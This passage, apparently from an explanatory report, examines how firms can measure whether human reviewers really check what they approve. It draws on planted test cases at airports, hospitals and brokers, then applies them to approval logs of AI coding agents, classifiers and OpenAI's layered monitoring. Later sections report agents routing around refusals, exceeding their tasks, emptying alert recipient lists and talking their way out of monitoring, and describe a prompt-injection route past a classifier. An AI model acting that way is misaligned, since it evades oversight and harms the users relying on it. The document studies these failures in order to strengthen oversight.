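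Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its classifier, an automated check that uses language models to decide whether an action is safe. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89.0%, including 800 that testers had approved. It missed six that testers had refused.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
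| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the classifier and the tester had both checked every command, and either could stop it, they would have stopped 943 commands. Adding the person raises detection from 89.0% to 89.6%.

That gain is smaller than you'd expect from the testers' overall score. If they had done as well on the 116 commands the classifier missed as they did overall, they would have caught about 16. They caught six, or 5%. The commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people too, so a firm can't work out how much a second check adds from how well that check does alone.

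Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as their sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester saw the command. If it didn't, the testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

### How far the experiment reaches

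The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, on code that wasn't theirs. Programmers working on their own files have more reason to read a command that would delete those files. Some testers may have reasoned that nothing in a test environment could do any harm. But they also knew someone was judging their work, which might have made them more careful than a person alone at home.

Their skill level is also unclear. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text but developers in its chart, according to Willison (2026), *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post that shares Anthropic's title. Someone who tests software but doesn't write it may read a dangerous command without recognising the danger.

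Each tester saw one planted command, so the 13.6% describes the group as a whole. Each person may have had roughly a one-in-seven chance of noticing the command, or one person in seven may have read every prompt while the others read none. Both would produce the same result, but only in the second case could a firm solve the problem by giving the job to the careful people. To find out which is true, a firm would have to test the same people repeatedly.

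Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in the study. A firm needs to know this, because software that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Earlier evidence suggests that the classifier didn't do well by blocking everything. When Anthropic ran a version of it on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

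The same test showed that real cases can be harder than planted ones. Anthropic collected 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The classifier let through 17% of these, compared with 11% of the planted commands. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A "clearly dangerous" planted command doesn't test very well whether a classifier can tell what the user agreed to.

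Willison agrees that the classifier is better than constant prompts, but notes that it would still have let through 11% of the harmful actions. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study to explain why it was making the classifier the default. But the gap between 14% and 89% is so wide that these limits are unlikely to reverse the finding for people clicking through routine prompts. The study is much weaker evidence about a specialist who reviews three high-risk actions a day.

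### Airports and the trouble with rare targets

Airports have used planted cases for years. Screeners almost never see a bomb in the X-ray images of bags they check, so nobody could judge them by the bombs they find. Threat image projection therefore adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who reports the weapon sees a message that it was artificial, and the system records a miss if he doesn't report it.

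Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of planted threat images. At many airports under EU rules, a screener who scores below the minimum has to retrain and pass a test before returning to work. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, reports that airports typically add a threat to 1% to 4% of images. She also compared screeners' scores with covert tests, in which people try to carry real threat items through the checkpoint, and concluded that planted images can be a valid measure of how well screeners detect threats.

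Planting test cases also changes how well people search, because people miss more of what they seldom see. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) provides the best evidence from a real workplace. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a hospital. Cancer remained rare, though its share of cases rose from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 planted cancers, or 30%.

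Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, in one sitting and missed only 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic. Both the setting and the share of cancers had changed, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. But the radiologists presumably tried at least as hard in the clinic, where they thought the patients were real.

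When targets are rare, people's willingness to report them seems to change more than their ability to recognize them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People needed more evidence before reporting a rare target, but they could tell targets from harmless items about as well as when targets were common. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. Small studies tended to find the largest shifts, so the average may be too high.

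The shift was larger when people learned after each item whether they had been right. Someone approving an agent's commands gets similar feedback when she clicks "yes" and nothing bad happens. After fifty harmless prompts, she may expect the next one to be harmless too. That could explain why Anthropic's testers got worse, though most of this research studied people searching pictures, and reading commands may work differently.

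Tiredness is another possible explanation, but the airport evidence for it is mixed. In one of Buser's laboratory studies, screeners maintained their performance for an hour without a break. In another, which followed screeners at work for four months, they caught fewer threats as a session went on, but only when they were handling many images per minute. A firm may therefore gain more by slowing the flow of prompts than by shortening the shift.

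Planted cases can partly undo the effect by making bad items seem more common. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test in which airport screeners checked five sets of bags, only the fourth of which contained many threats. They did better on that set, and the improvement lasted into the fifth. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, got a similar result by scattering planted targets among the real trials in a letter-search task with 102 students.

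In another experiment, though, the benefit depended on how often the planted letter matched the one people had to find. If that holds for compliance work, a broker that plants only wash sales will make its reviewers more alert to wash sales but no better at spotting spoofing. The planted cases should cover the main kinds of misconduct the firm is likely to encounter.

### How many planted cases are enough

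A few planted cases can't tell a careless reviewer from an unlucky one. If his chance of catching each case is the same, then:

*Chance of catching none = (1 − catch rate)^(number of planted cases)*

A reviewer who catches 13.6%, like the average tester in Anthropic's study, has a 48% chance of missing all five planted cases. With 20 cases, the chance of missing them all falls to about 5%. If a reviewer does miss all 20, the firm can be fairly confident that he catches less than about 14% of such cases.

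If a reviewer misses none of 30 planted cases, his true miss rate is probably below about 10%, because at a higher rate he would have missed at least one of the 30 more than 95% of the time. Dividing three by the number of cases gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

| Planted cases | Chance that a reviewer with a 13.6% catch rate catches none | Highest likely miss rate if he misses none |
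|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 45% |
| 10 | 23% | 26% |
| 20 | 5% | 14% |
| 30 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 3% |

Ranking competent reviewers takes more cases because the differences between them are small. Buser found that an airport needs about 100 planted images per screener before the scores are reasonably consistent. If a threat appears in 1% to 4% of images, a screener has to look at 2,500 to 10,000 images to see that many.

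Someone who reviews alerts works much more slowly. If he closes 96 alerts a day and the firm makes one in every hundred a planted test case, he will see about 20 planted cases in a month and 100 in five months. Within weeks, the firm can identify a reviewer who reads nothing, but it should wait longer before deciding that one who catches 85% is worse than one who catches 90%.

These calculations apply only to items like the planted ones. A reviewer who catches all 30 obvious wash sales may still miss most of the subtle ones, so the firm should report results separately by type and difficulty.

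### Objections to planting

A firm can tell its reviewers that it plants test cases without telling them which ones. This weakens the objection that planted cases deceive staff, which is strongest when a firm plants cases secretly and dismisses reviewers who fail them. The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study agreed in advance to take part, and none reported recognising a planted mammogram.

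Announcing the tests may make reviewers more careful, so a short test will overstate how well they usually perform. If the firm plants cases all year, reviewers always work under those conditions, and the score reflects their normal performance. Using a first bad score to decide who needs training, as the airports do, gives reviewers less reason to resent the tests.

The firm must also keep planted cases from affecting people outside it. A reviewer who mistakes a planted money-laundering case for a real one might escalate it until someone files a suspicious activity report about a customer who doesn't exist. At the hospital, radiologists learned that a case was planted only when they tried to enter a final abnormal report, and the researchers kept the cases out of the official results. A broker needs a similar safeguard to stop planted cases before anything reaches a customer or the Treasury.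 It also needs a sealed list of the planted cases, so that an examiner doesn't later mistake them for false records.

The reviewers' time is a smaller problem. Reviewing 100 planted cases at five minutes each takes a little over eight hours, spread over five months. Writing believable cases may take longer, particularly if each needs a customer history and matching records in other systems.

Having a second reviewer check every item would take far more work. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, ran two small laboratory experiments to test whether planted cases would be a better use of the same effort. In one arrangement, two people independently searched the same images and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image, and the time saved was used for planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The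 participants knew that some targets were planted.

People found more of the real targets when extra ones were planted, but they also raised more false alarms, and Chen and Howe found no convincing improvement in their ability to tell targets from non-targets. They recommended against a clinical trial. The extra false alarms may be acceptable to a compliance team if an escalation takes an hour and a missed fraud costs customers millions, but they would not be worthwhile for a team that already has more escalations than it can investigate. The experiments tested planting as a way to improve detection, and a firm that plants one case in a hundred to measure its reviewers would change their work much less.

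The most serious difficulty with planted cases is that a reviewer who can recognise them will score well without reading the real items. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images from their own airport, and 34% looked artificial in some detail or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share depended heavily on where the software placed the weapon. It was 65% when the weapon was among loose items in a tray and 8% when it was in a bag.

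Reviewers can also spot a test by recognising the people involved. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, describes covert tests in which local officials sent people through checkpoints with forbidden items. Several airports struggled to find anyone the screeners wouldn't recognise. When an outside contractor ran the same kind of test at 40 airports, the screeners did worse, which suggested that the local tests had overstated their performance.

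A firm can make planted cases harder to recognize by altering real old cases instead of inventing new ones, having someone outside the team prepare them, and retiring each case after a few uses. It can also ask reviewers afterwards which items they thought were tests. If they name the planted cases much more often than chance, the scores are too high. A very low score is still informative, since recognition would only have raised it.

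The examiner should also check that the tests took place. GAO found that nearly 14% of US airports sent in no results from their planted images in 2013, although the rules required monthly reports. Some older machines couldn't upload results automatically, and software problems had earlier kept the planted images switched off on new machines for long periods. Like a sign-off, a written policy on planted cases doesn't prove that the work was done, so she should ask how many planted cases each reviewer saw last month.

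### Reviewing closed items again

Planted cases show how a reviewer handles misconduct that somebody thought of in advance. To find what the reviewer missed among real items, the firm needs a repeat review, in which a second person independently examines items the first has already signed off.

Hospitals do repeat reviews of mammograms. When a woman turns out to have cancer, radiologists go back to her earlier images, which the screening programme had passed as normal, and look for signs of the tumour. European guidelines and the manual of Norway's screening programme recommend regular reviews of this kind, according to *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer*.

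The examiner should draw the sample herself from the complete list of closed items, because a firm that chooses the sample may send her its best work. A random sample is simplest, but it may contain very few of the alerts that matter most. She can instead divide the list by reviewer and type of alert, and take more from the groups that worry her, such as very fast closures. She then has to weight the results, so that a group that supplied half the sample but only a tenth of the closures counts for a tenth of the total.

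As in the auditors' test, the second reviewer should see only what the first reviewer could see, without the first reviewer's name, decision or closing note, and shouldn't know what happened later. Evans and colleagues note that estimates of missed cancers range from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether the person looking back knows that cancer appeared later. *In-depth Retrospective Review of Originally Negative Screening Mammograms* reports that reviewers judged 19% of a set of earlier images to show a clearly visible tumour that the normal procedure had missed, compared with 12% when they judged the images without clinical information.

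Those reviewers also knew they were looking at an unusual set of difficult cases, which probably made them more suspicious than a radiologist would be on an ordinary day. The examiner can reduce this bias by mixing some escalated alerts and ordinary new ones into the sample, so the second reviewer can't assume somebody closed every item. If the two reviewers disagree, a third person should settle it without knowing which reviewer made which decision.

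A low error rate among closed alerts can still mean that the team missed a large share of the cases it should have escalated. Suppose a team escalates 100 alerts, all correctly, and closes 4,000. The second reviewer examines 200 of the closed alerts at random and finds six that the team should have escalated, an error rate of 3%. At that rate, the team missed about 120 cases among the 4,000 it closed, so it caught 100 of about 220, or 45%.

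Six cases are too few for a precise answer. The true number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 255, which would mean the team caught between 28% and 69%. A larger sample would narrow the range. At five minutes each, the 200 reviews take about 17 hours, so a firm could repeat them every quarter and add up the results.

The estimate is also likely to be too low, because the second reviewer will miss things too. Chen and Howe cite earlier research in which a second searcher tended to miss the same targets as the first, and the overlap in Anthropic's experiment suggests the same. The examiner can measure the second reviewer's miss rate by planting a few known bad cases in the sample. If the second reviewer catches only 80% of them, finding six real misses probably means there were seven or eight, and perhaps more if the real misses are harder to spot than the planted cases.

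Anthropic used a language model to regrade Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions where people approved each action, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. These percentages don't show how often ordinary sessions go wrong, because the sample included only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data. Users also chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

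### Look-backs in money-laundering cases

In money-laundering enforcement, a repeat review of past transactions is called a look-back. A regulator may require one as part of a settlement, as FinCEN did with Canaccord. A firm may also start one when it learns of an investigation. The reviewers go back through a fixed period, apply the rules the firm should have applied, and file the missing suspicious activity reports.

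CommunityBank of Texas did its look-back after FinCEN began investigating. FinCEN accused the bank of failing to file at least 17 reports, and Money Laundering Watch points out that 17 is the number the bank filed late after the look-back. The true number may be higher, because the count depends on how hard the bank looked. A bank has reason to show that it is cooperating, but every additional missed report it finds is evidence against it. An independent consultant has less reason to stop early, especially if the regulator approves the method first.

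FinCEN's three examples at CommunityBank were all customers who were later convicted or indicted. Starting with such customers makes sense because their guilt is clearer, but a look-back limited to them will find only criminals whom others have already caught. It is also prone to hindsight bias, because a payment looks more suspicious once the customer has pleaded guilty. A random sample of the other closed alerts avoids both problems.

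That sample should include alerts about customers the bank had already reported. CommunityBank's staff closed later alerts on some suspicious accounts with a note that the bank had already filed a report and the next review wasn't yet due. The note may have been accurate each time, but it was no evidence that the new transactions were harmless. A second reviewer who sees the transactions without the note has to decide whether they called for another report.

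## Judging human approvals of AI agents' actions

An examiner learns more from these tests together than from any one of them. In an invented log of one week, a programming agent that works on the code and servers of an engineer's firm asked for her permission 1,030 times. She approved 1,000 requests and refused 30, an approval rate of 97%.

Nobody can edit the log. It contains the time of each request and answer, a copy of what the reviewer's screen displayed, the details she opened, any changes she made to a request before approving it, and her reasons for refusing. The firm also planted ten dangerous requests that could not run. She refused four and approved six, and those six are among the 1,000 approvals.

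| Group | Approved | Refused | Median review time | What the screen displayed | Details opened | Edited before approval | Planted cases refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine commands, such as running tests | 540 | 2 | 0.8 seconds | The whole command | None to open | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Long commands | 210 | 3 | 1.6 seconds | The first line, with a link to the rest | 0 | 0 | 0 of 2 |
| File changes on Thursday afternoon | 120 | 0 | 1.5 seconds | All the changed lines | None to open | 0 | None planted |
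| Other file changes | 90 | 7 | 25 seconds | All the changed lines | None to open | 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Changes to live systems | 25 | 7 | 3 minutes | The command, with a link to the records it affects | Every time | 6 | 2 of 2 |
| Plans | 15 | 11 | 2 minutes | The whole plan | None to open | 9 | 1 of 1 |

For each group, the examiner can conclude that the log shows a real review, that it shows nominal approval, or that it doesn't have enough evidence to tell which.

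Approval time can't settle whether the engineer reviewed the routine commands, because most were single lines she had approved dozens of times and could recognise in under a second. She missed all three planted cases, each a familiar command with a harmful ending. This suggests she wasn't checking carefully, but someone who catches half of such cases would still miss three in a row one time in eight. The firm could plant more cases, or it could let exact repeats run without asking her.

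The log shows that the reviewer approved the long commands in name only. Her screen cut each one off after the first line and she never opened the rest, so she didn't know what she was approving, however long she looked. In both planted cases the dangerous part came after the cut, so they expose a bad display and are weak evidence about her attention. The firm should fix the screen before it disciplines her.

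On Thursday afternoon the reviewer approved 120 file changes in three minutes. They contained 6,000 changed lines, so she approved about 33 lines per second. Fast approvals can be legitimate if the reviewer has read the material beforehand, as a compliance officer at a broker might do with a printout. But the agent wrote the first of these changes at 4:40 p.m. and she approved the last at 4:55, so she had at most 15 minutes to read them. Even at one line per second, she could have read only 900 lines, or 15%. Most of these approvals were therefore nominal, though the log doesn't show which changes, if any, she read.

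The other 90 file changes are harder to judge. A typical one had about 20 changed lines, which a quick reader could read in 25 seconds. But she had three sessions open, and requests from all three were often waiting together. If three requests are on her screen for the same minute, the log records three minutes of review when she had only one. The examiner should count each minute once, and even then can't tell which request she was reading. Two of her refusals named a real fault in the code, so she read at least some of the changes. The log can't show whether she read the rest, so a colleague would have to review a sample again.

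The reviewer gave real scrutiny to changes to live systems, the ones customers depend on. She opened the list of affected records every time. She edited six commands, once adding a condition that limited a deletion to test accounts, and a colleague could confirm her reasons for the refusals. Her edits are evidence that she had the skill to review the commands, and the agent complied with her refusals, which suggests she also had the authority to stop it. She caught both planted cases, but this adds only a little evidence, since someone who catches 22% of such cases would catch two out of two about 5% of the time.

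She also reviewed the plans, rejecting 11 of 26 and changing nine of those she approved. These decisions don't show whether she reviewed the commands the agent later ran.

The log shows that the engineer really reviewed 40 of the actions she approved and approved about 330 in name only. It is not enough to classify the other 630. Her supervision looks much better judged by time than by these counts. If the medians are typical, she spent about two thirds of her reviewing time on those 40, which include every change to a live system. Her 97% approval rate and her score of four out of ten would not have shown where she concentrated her reviewing.

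| Signal | What it can do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary information that never reached the screen | Rule out a real review | Nobody can judge what she hasn't seen, unless she saw it elsewhere |
| Too little time between the agent's request and the approval | Rule out a real review | The item didn't exist earlier |
| An edit that removes a fault | Support one | She had to find the fault first |
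| A reason with a correct fact that wasn't on the screen | Support one | She had to look it up, unless software wrote the reason |
| Several planted cases caught | Support one | Random refusals would rarely catch them all |
| A click, a high approval rate or a stock reason | Nothing alone | Careful and careless reviewers both produce them |
| A long review time | Nothing alone | She may have been working in another window |

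### Where the brokerage cases stop helping

The lessons of the brokerage cases apply well to AI agents when the question is about the record. An examiner of an agent's log still needs a record that the reviewer can't change, looks for batches, and asks what the screen left out. The agent's log is even stricter than Jose Centeno's at Canaccord because it shows when each request was created, so a reviewer can't claim to have read the request before then.

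*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, notes that agents are designed to look for another approach after a user rejects one. This is often helpful, but the new approach may cause the same harm. If an engineer refuses a command that deletes a folder, the agent might write a small program that empties it. The examiner should therefore check the log for what the agent did after each refusal.

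Several people in the study also described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked. Each approval can then be sound even though the finished work goes well beyond the task. Reviewing individual commands won't catch this, so somebody has to compare the result with the original request.

One approval in a log may cover hundreds of later actions, because programming agents often let the user approve a whole type of command for the session or permanently. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had either turned off all permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer's operating system. The log should link each action to the click that allowed it.

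Reviewers may also learn little from the command they are shown. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved everything in advance, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A trading supervisor who approves a sale of 20,000 shares knows what the order will do. A request to run a program called "setup.py" looks routine, but whoever approves it approves anything that program contains.

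Finally, the engineer is checking work that she ordered and wants finished. No equivalent of the brokerage rule against self-supervision applies when she approves her own agent's commands under a deadline. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that participants admitted skipping reviews under time pressure and clicking through familiar prompts. Repeated approval may reflect habit or haste, so a firm shouldn't take it as a sign that its staff trust the agent.

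### Supervising by interrupting

A user can also supervise an agent by letting it work and stopping it when something looks wrong. Anthropic published a study of this in February 2026. According to the study's summary in CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often than beginners but also interrupt more often.

Notes on the study at jc-aiwiki give the numbers. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and those with at least 750 did so in more than 40%. Meanwhile, the interruption rate rose from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. (A turn is the stretch of work an agent does between the user's messages.)

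Suppose an experienced user turns off approval prompts, watches the agent's output for an hour, and stops it twice, once just before it overwrites a colleague's work. The approval log would be blank for that hour, just as it would be if he had gone to lunch instead of watching. Peter Auzers had the same problem at Wedbush, where his daily on-screen checks left almost no written record.

The examiner needs a record of interruptions that includes what the agent was doing, what the user typed next, and whether the action had already finished. Interrupting the agent can stop a long task that is slowly going wrong, but it is a poor safeguard against a single bad command. The median turn in Anthropic's study lasted about 45 seconds, and deleting a database can take less than a second.

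Users may interrupt an agent more often without supervising it better. Someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, while someone who has turned off the prompts can only interrupt, so the interruption rate would rise even if both paid the same attention. Some interruptions just add an instruction, and the people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start. According to the copy of the study at The Greek Courier, Claude Code's default was manual approval, so part of the change may be users adjusting the settings to suit themselves. Experienced users still interrupt only 9% of turns, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concluded that they don't intervene much more often.

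Agents are harder to watch when one person runs several at once. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, says he usually has three or four sessions open and checks in when he needs to. He started one agent at 10 p.m. and it worked until 5 a.m., when only the finished code was left to review.

### How people review code that agents write

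Programmers usually submit finished code as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that others can inspect before someone merges them into the project. Many projects do this in public, so researchers can count the reviews.

The share of agent-written pull requests that appear unreviewed depends heavily on what a study counts as a review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review activity on 61% of 33,596 pull requests that agents had written for popular projects. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) evidently used the same collection but counted only 7,408 that received feedback, leaving 78% without any. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found no review comments on 90.6% of the requests it studied. Agents wrote 72% of the comments in the first study, so even a long discussion may contain little human review.

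People may give agents' code less attention than each other's, but the evidence conflicts. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that 50.2% of agents' pull requests received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of people's, and that agents' requests spent less time in review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments on average than people's did. Both findings could be true of the same projects, because a few very long discussions can raise the average even when half the requests get no comments.

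*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds may come from closer reading or from worse code. The figure also leaves out requests that nobody discussed.

None of these studies measured how long anyone spent reading. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* measured the time until the first comment, which includes any nights and weekends in between, so a long wait is no evidence of care. A very short wait can still rule out a review. If someone merges 2,000 changed lines 40 seconds after the agent submits them, nobody has read them all.

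A lack of comments is ambiguous here too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* points out that a project's maintainers may inspect a request without commenting. Unless the timing shows whether a review took place, an examiner who finds no comments should reach the third verdict and then ask for records of who opened the changes.

She should also check who did the reviewing. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that, on some measures, most agent-written code was reviewed only by the person who ran the agent or by no one. On other measures, projects seemed to handle it much like any other code. Review by the operator alone is more worrying if the operator had already approved the agent's commands by reflex, because a second approval from the same inattentive person adds little.

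### Whether automatic checks should replace most prompts

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made automatic checking the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. A classifier now examines each action. If it blocks three in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval.

The best argument for this change is that people have limited attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical systems guarding the same agent. One sends its reviewer five approval requests, and she reads each carefully. The other sends hundreds, and by the 300th harmless request its reviewer is so used to clicking "approve" that he lets a malicious one through. The second system has more human involvement but a worse result. In the invented log, spending one minute on each of the 1,030 requests would take the engineer more than 17 hours. If she saw only the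 58 plans and changes to live systems, she could spend five minutes on each and finish in under five hours.

People also tend to turn off prompts that appear constantly. For many users, the realistic alternative to a classifier is no check at all, and a classifier that catches 89% of planted commands is much better than that. It can also catch mistakes that look routine. When someone at Anthropic asked for an account that could only read billing data, the agent tried to use one with full administrative control, and the classifier blocked the attempt. A classifier that blocked too much would bring back the constant interruptions, but so far that seems avoidable. Cursor, which makes a rival programming tool, reports that its automatic review interrupts users at least once in only about 7% of chats.

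Supporters of the change still want people to make some decisions. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live production infrastructure by hand. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he checks each action by hand when working on such systems, adding, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens."

One argument against relying on the classifier is that it missed 11% of the planted commands. At that rate, if a firm's agents attempt 100 clearly dangerous actions in a year, about 11 would get through, and one may be enough to destroy a customer database.

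Deliberate attacks are a bigger worry. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page, to make it act against its user. Anthropic commissioned a test by Trajectory Labs in which none of 720 such attempts succeeded against three Claude models with automatic checking. The attempts consisted of 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, so if the ten attempts at a scenario tend to end the same way, the true success rate for attacks of this kind could be as high as about 4%. The testers had also tuned the attacks against an older model, whereas a real attacker could keep adjusting an attack until it worked on the current system.

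Willison wants more independent confirmation, and describes an attack he doesn't think any version of the classifier could stop. Outside software comes with instructions to download some files before running its tests. Every command looks normal, but the downloading program steals the user's data. An attacker who finds one such gap can reuse it against everyone with the same classifier, while human lapses are more scattered.

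Classifiers can also misjudge what the user allowed. According to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an earlier benchmark found that automated permission systems missed some actions that went beyond what the user allowed when the request was deliberately ambiguous. Users have an advantage in these cases because they know what they meant, but only if they read the approval prompt.

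The last objection is that somebody must answer for the outcome. A regulator can question, suspend or fine an engineer, but not a classifier. If a firm can blame the software for every mistake, its managers have less reason to prevent mistakes.

The evidence so far favors replacing routine prompts. Anthropic's testers caught hardly any of the planted commands that the classifier missed, so bringing back the prompts would recover very little of the 11%. Attacks like Willison's would probably get past a tired person too. He proposes running the agent where it can't reach data or tools that could do serious harm, which is a better remedy.

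Firms have a good reason to keep a named person answerable for an agent's actions, but that person needn't approve every one. Centeno's job made him answerable for reports that nobody could have read, and this didn't make customers any safer. A firm can instead name someone who decides which actions need human approval, sees how often the classifier fails, and has the power to restrict the agent.

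That person should identify the weighty decisions by what each action affects. If the classifier refers only the actions it flags as dangerous, the dangerous ones it misses will never reach a human. A fixed rule that every change to a live database needs approval doesn't depend on the classifier. Engineers at Nuro and the healthcare company Garner Health similarly don't let the agent write to other people without their approval. Nobody can list every harmful action in advance, so the classifier should still check whatever the rules leave out.

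### Alerts that nobody may have time to read

Automatic checks produce alerts, and a person has to review at least some of them. As at a broker, an examiner can ask how many alerts arrive, how long they wait, and who closes them.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes how the company monitors the agents its staff use. It lists four automatic layers, followed by human response. Probes check a model's internal activity for warning signs, a second model reviews what the agent did, an investigative agent looks further, and an automated investigation follows. OpenAI also monitors every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

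People at the end of such a chain can have a short queue because little is wrong or because the earlier layers discard too much. The second-level reviewers at Instinet never saw the alerts that the first level had closed. To find out which it is, a company can plant simulated attacks and follow them through every layer:

*Chance that a person acts = share of activity monitored × share of attacks flagged × share of those that reach a person × share the person escalates*

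Suppose a company monitors 95% of its agents' activity, flags 90% of the attacks there, passes 80% of those to a person, and the person escalates 85%. Each share is high, but together they mean that the company acts on only 58% of attacks. OpenAI tests its system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and it audits current traffic. To judge the human part, an outsider would need all four shares, including how many flagged attacks reach a person and how many of those the person escalates.

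In an earlier version of the system, around 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts that needed human review, many of them from deliberate tests, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI coding agents monitoring system tracks chain of thought for misalignment*. At an hour each, one person could review them in about 25 working weeks, so a small team could keep up unless the alerts came in bursts or the company has since expanded its monitoring faster than its staff.

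Speed matters more here than it does at a broker. *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* reports that the earlier system gave each interaction a severity level within 30 minutes of its end. An agent can do a great deal of damage in that time. Only the highest level pages OpenAI's security team immediately, as Zorz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*. For every other level, an examiner should ask how long after the agent's action a person first opened the alert.

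She should also confirm that the alerts arrive. In one incident Zorz describes, an agent's helper program emptied the lists of people who receive alerts. The monitor kept recording problems, but nobody was alerted, so an empty inbox would have wrongly suggested that there were none. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that an outside test by the evaluation group METR also found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring coverage as of July 2026.

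An outside auditor could also test the closed alerts by the PCAOB staff's method, repeating a sample of the reviews.

### What it costs to measure reviewers

The invented log is useful because it records so much about one employee. To know which request she was reading, her firm would have to track which window was in front, when she scrolled and how long she paused. The same data would show when she took breaks and how her pace changed over the day. A manager could use it to rank staff by speed, which would encourage the quick clicking the firm wants to stop. The firm can limit the intrusion by recording activity only while a request is open, deleting the details after a fixed period, and keeping them out of decisions about pay.

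Measuring reviews also changes how people do them. If the firm treats edits as evidence of a real review, engineers may start changing a word or two. If it counts how often they open the details of a request, they may open every link without reading any. Planted cases are harder to game, but an engineer who suspects one may spend her time guessing which requests are tests.

Unlike a broker's compliance officer, who can't switch off his exception reports, many engineers can turn off an agent's permission prompts. Once they do, the firm has no approvals to measure. A firm that monitors its reviewers closely should therefore also track how many sessions run without prompts, and treat a sudden rise as a response to the monitoring.

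Checking approvals also takes time. Writing a reason at every prompt would take the engineer almost three hours a week, even at ten seconds each, and most of the reasons would be stock phrases. A colleague would need two and a half hours to review 50 of her approvals again at three minutes each. Doing this every week for 100 engineers would take 250 hours, the work of more than six full-time staff. Repeating only five reviews per engineer, all of changes to live systems, would take 25 hours a week.
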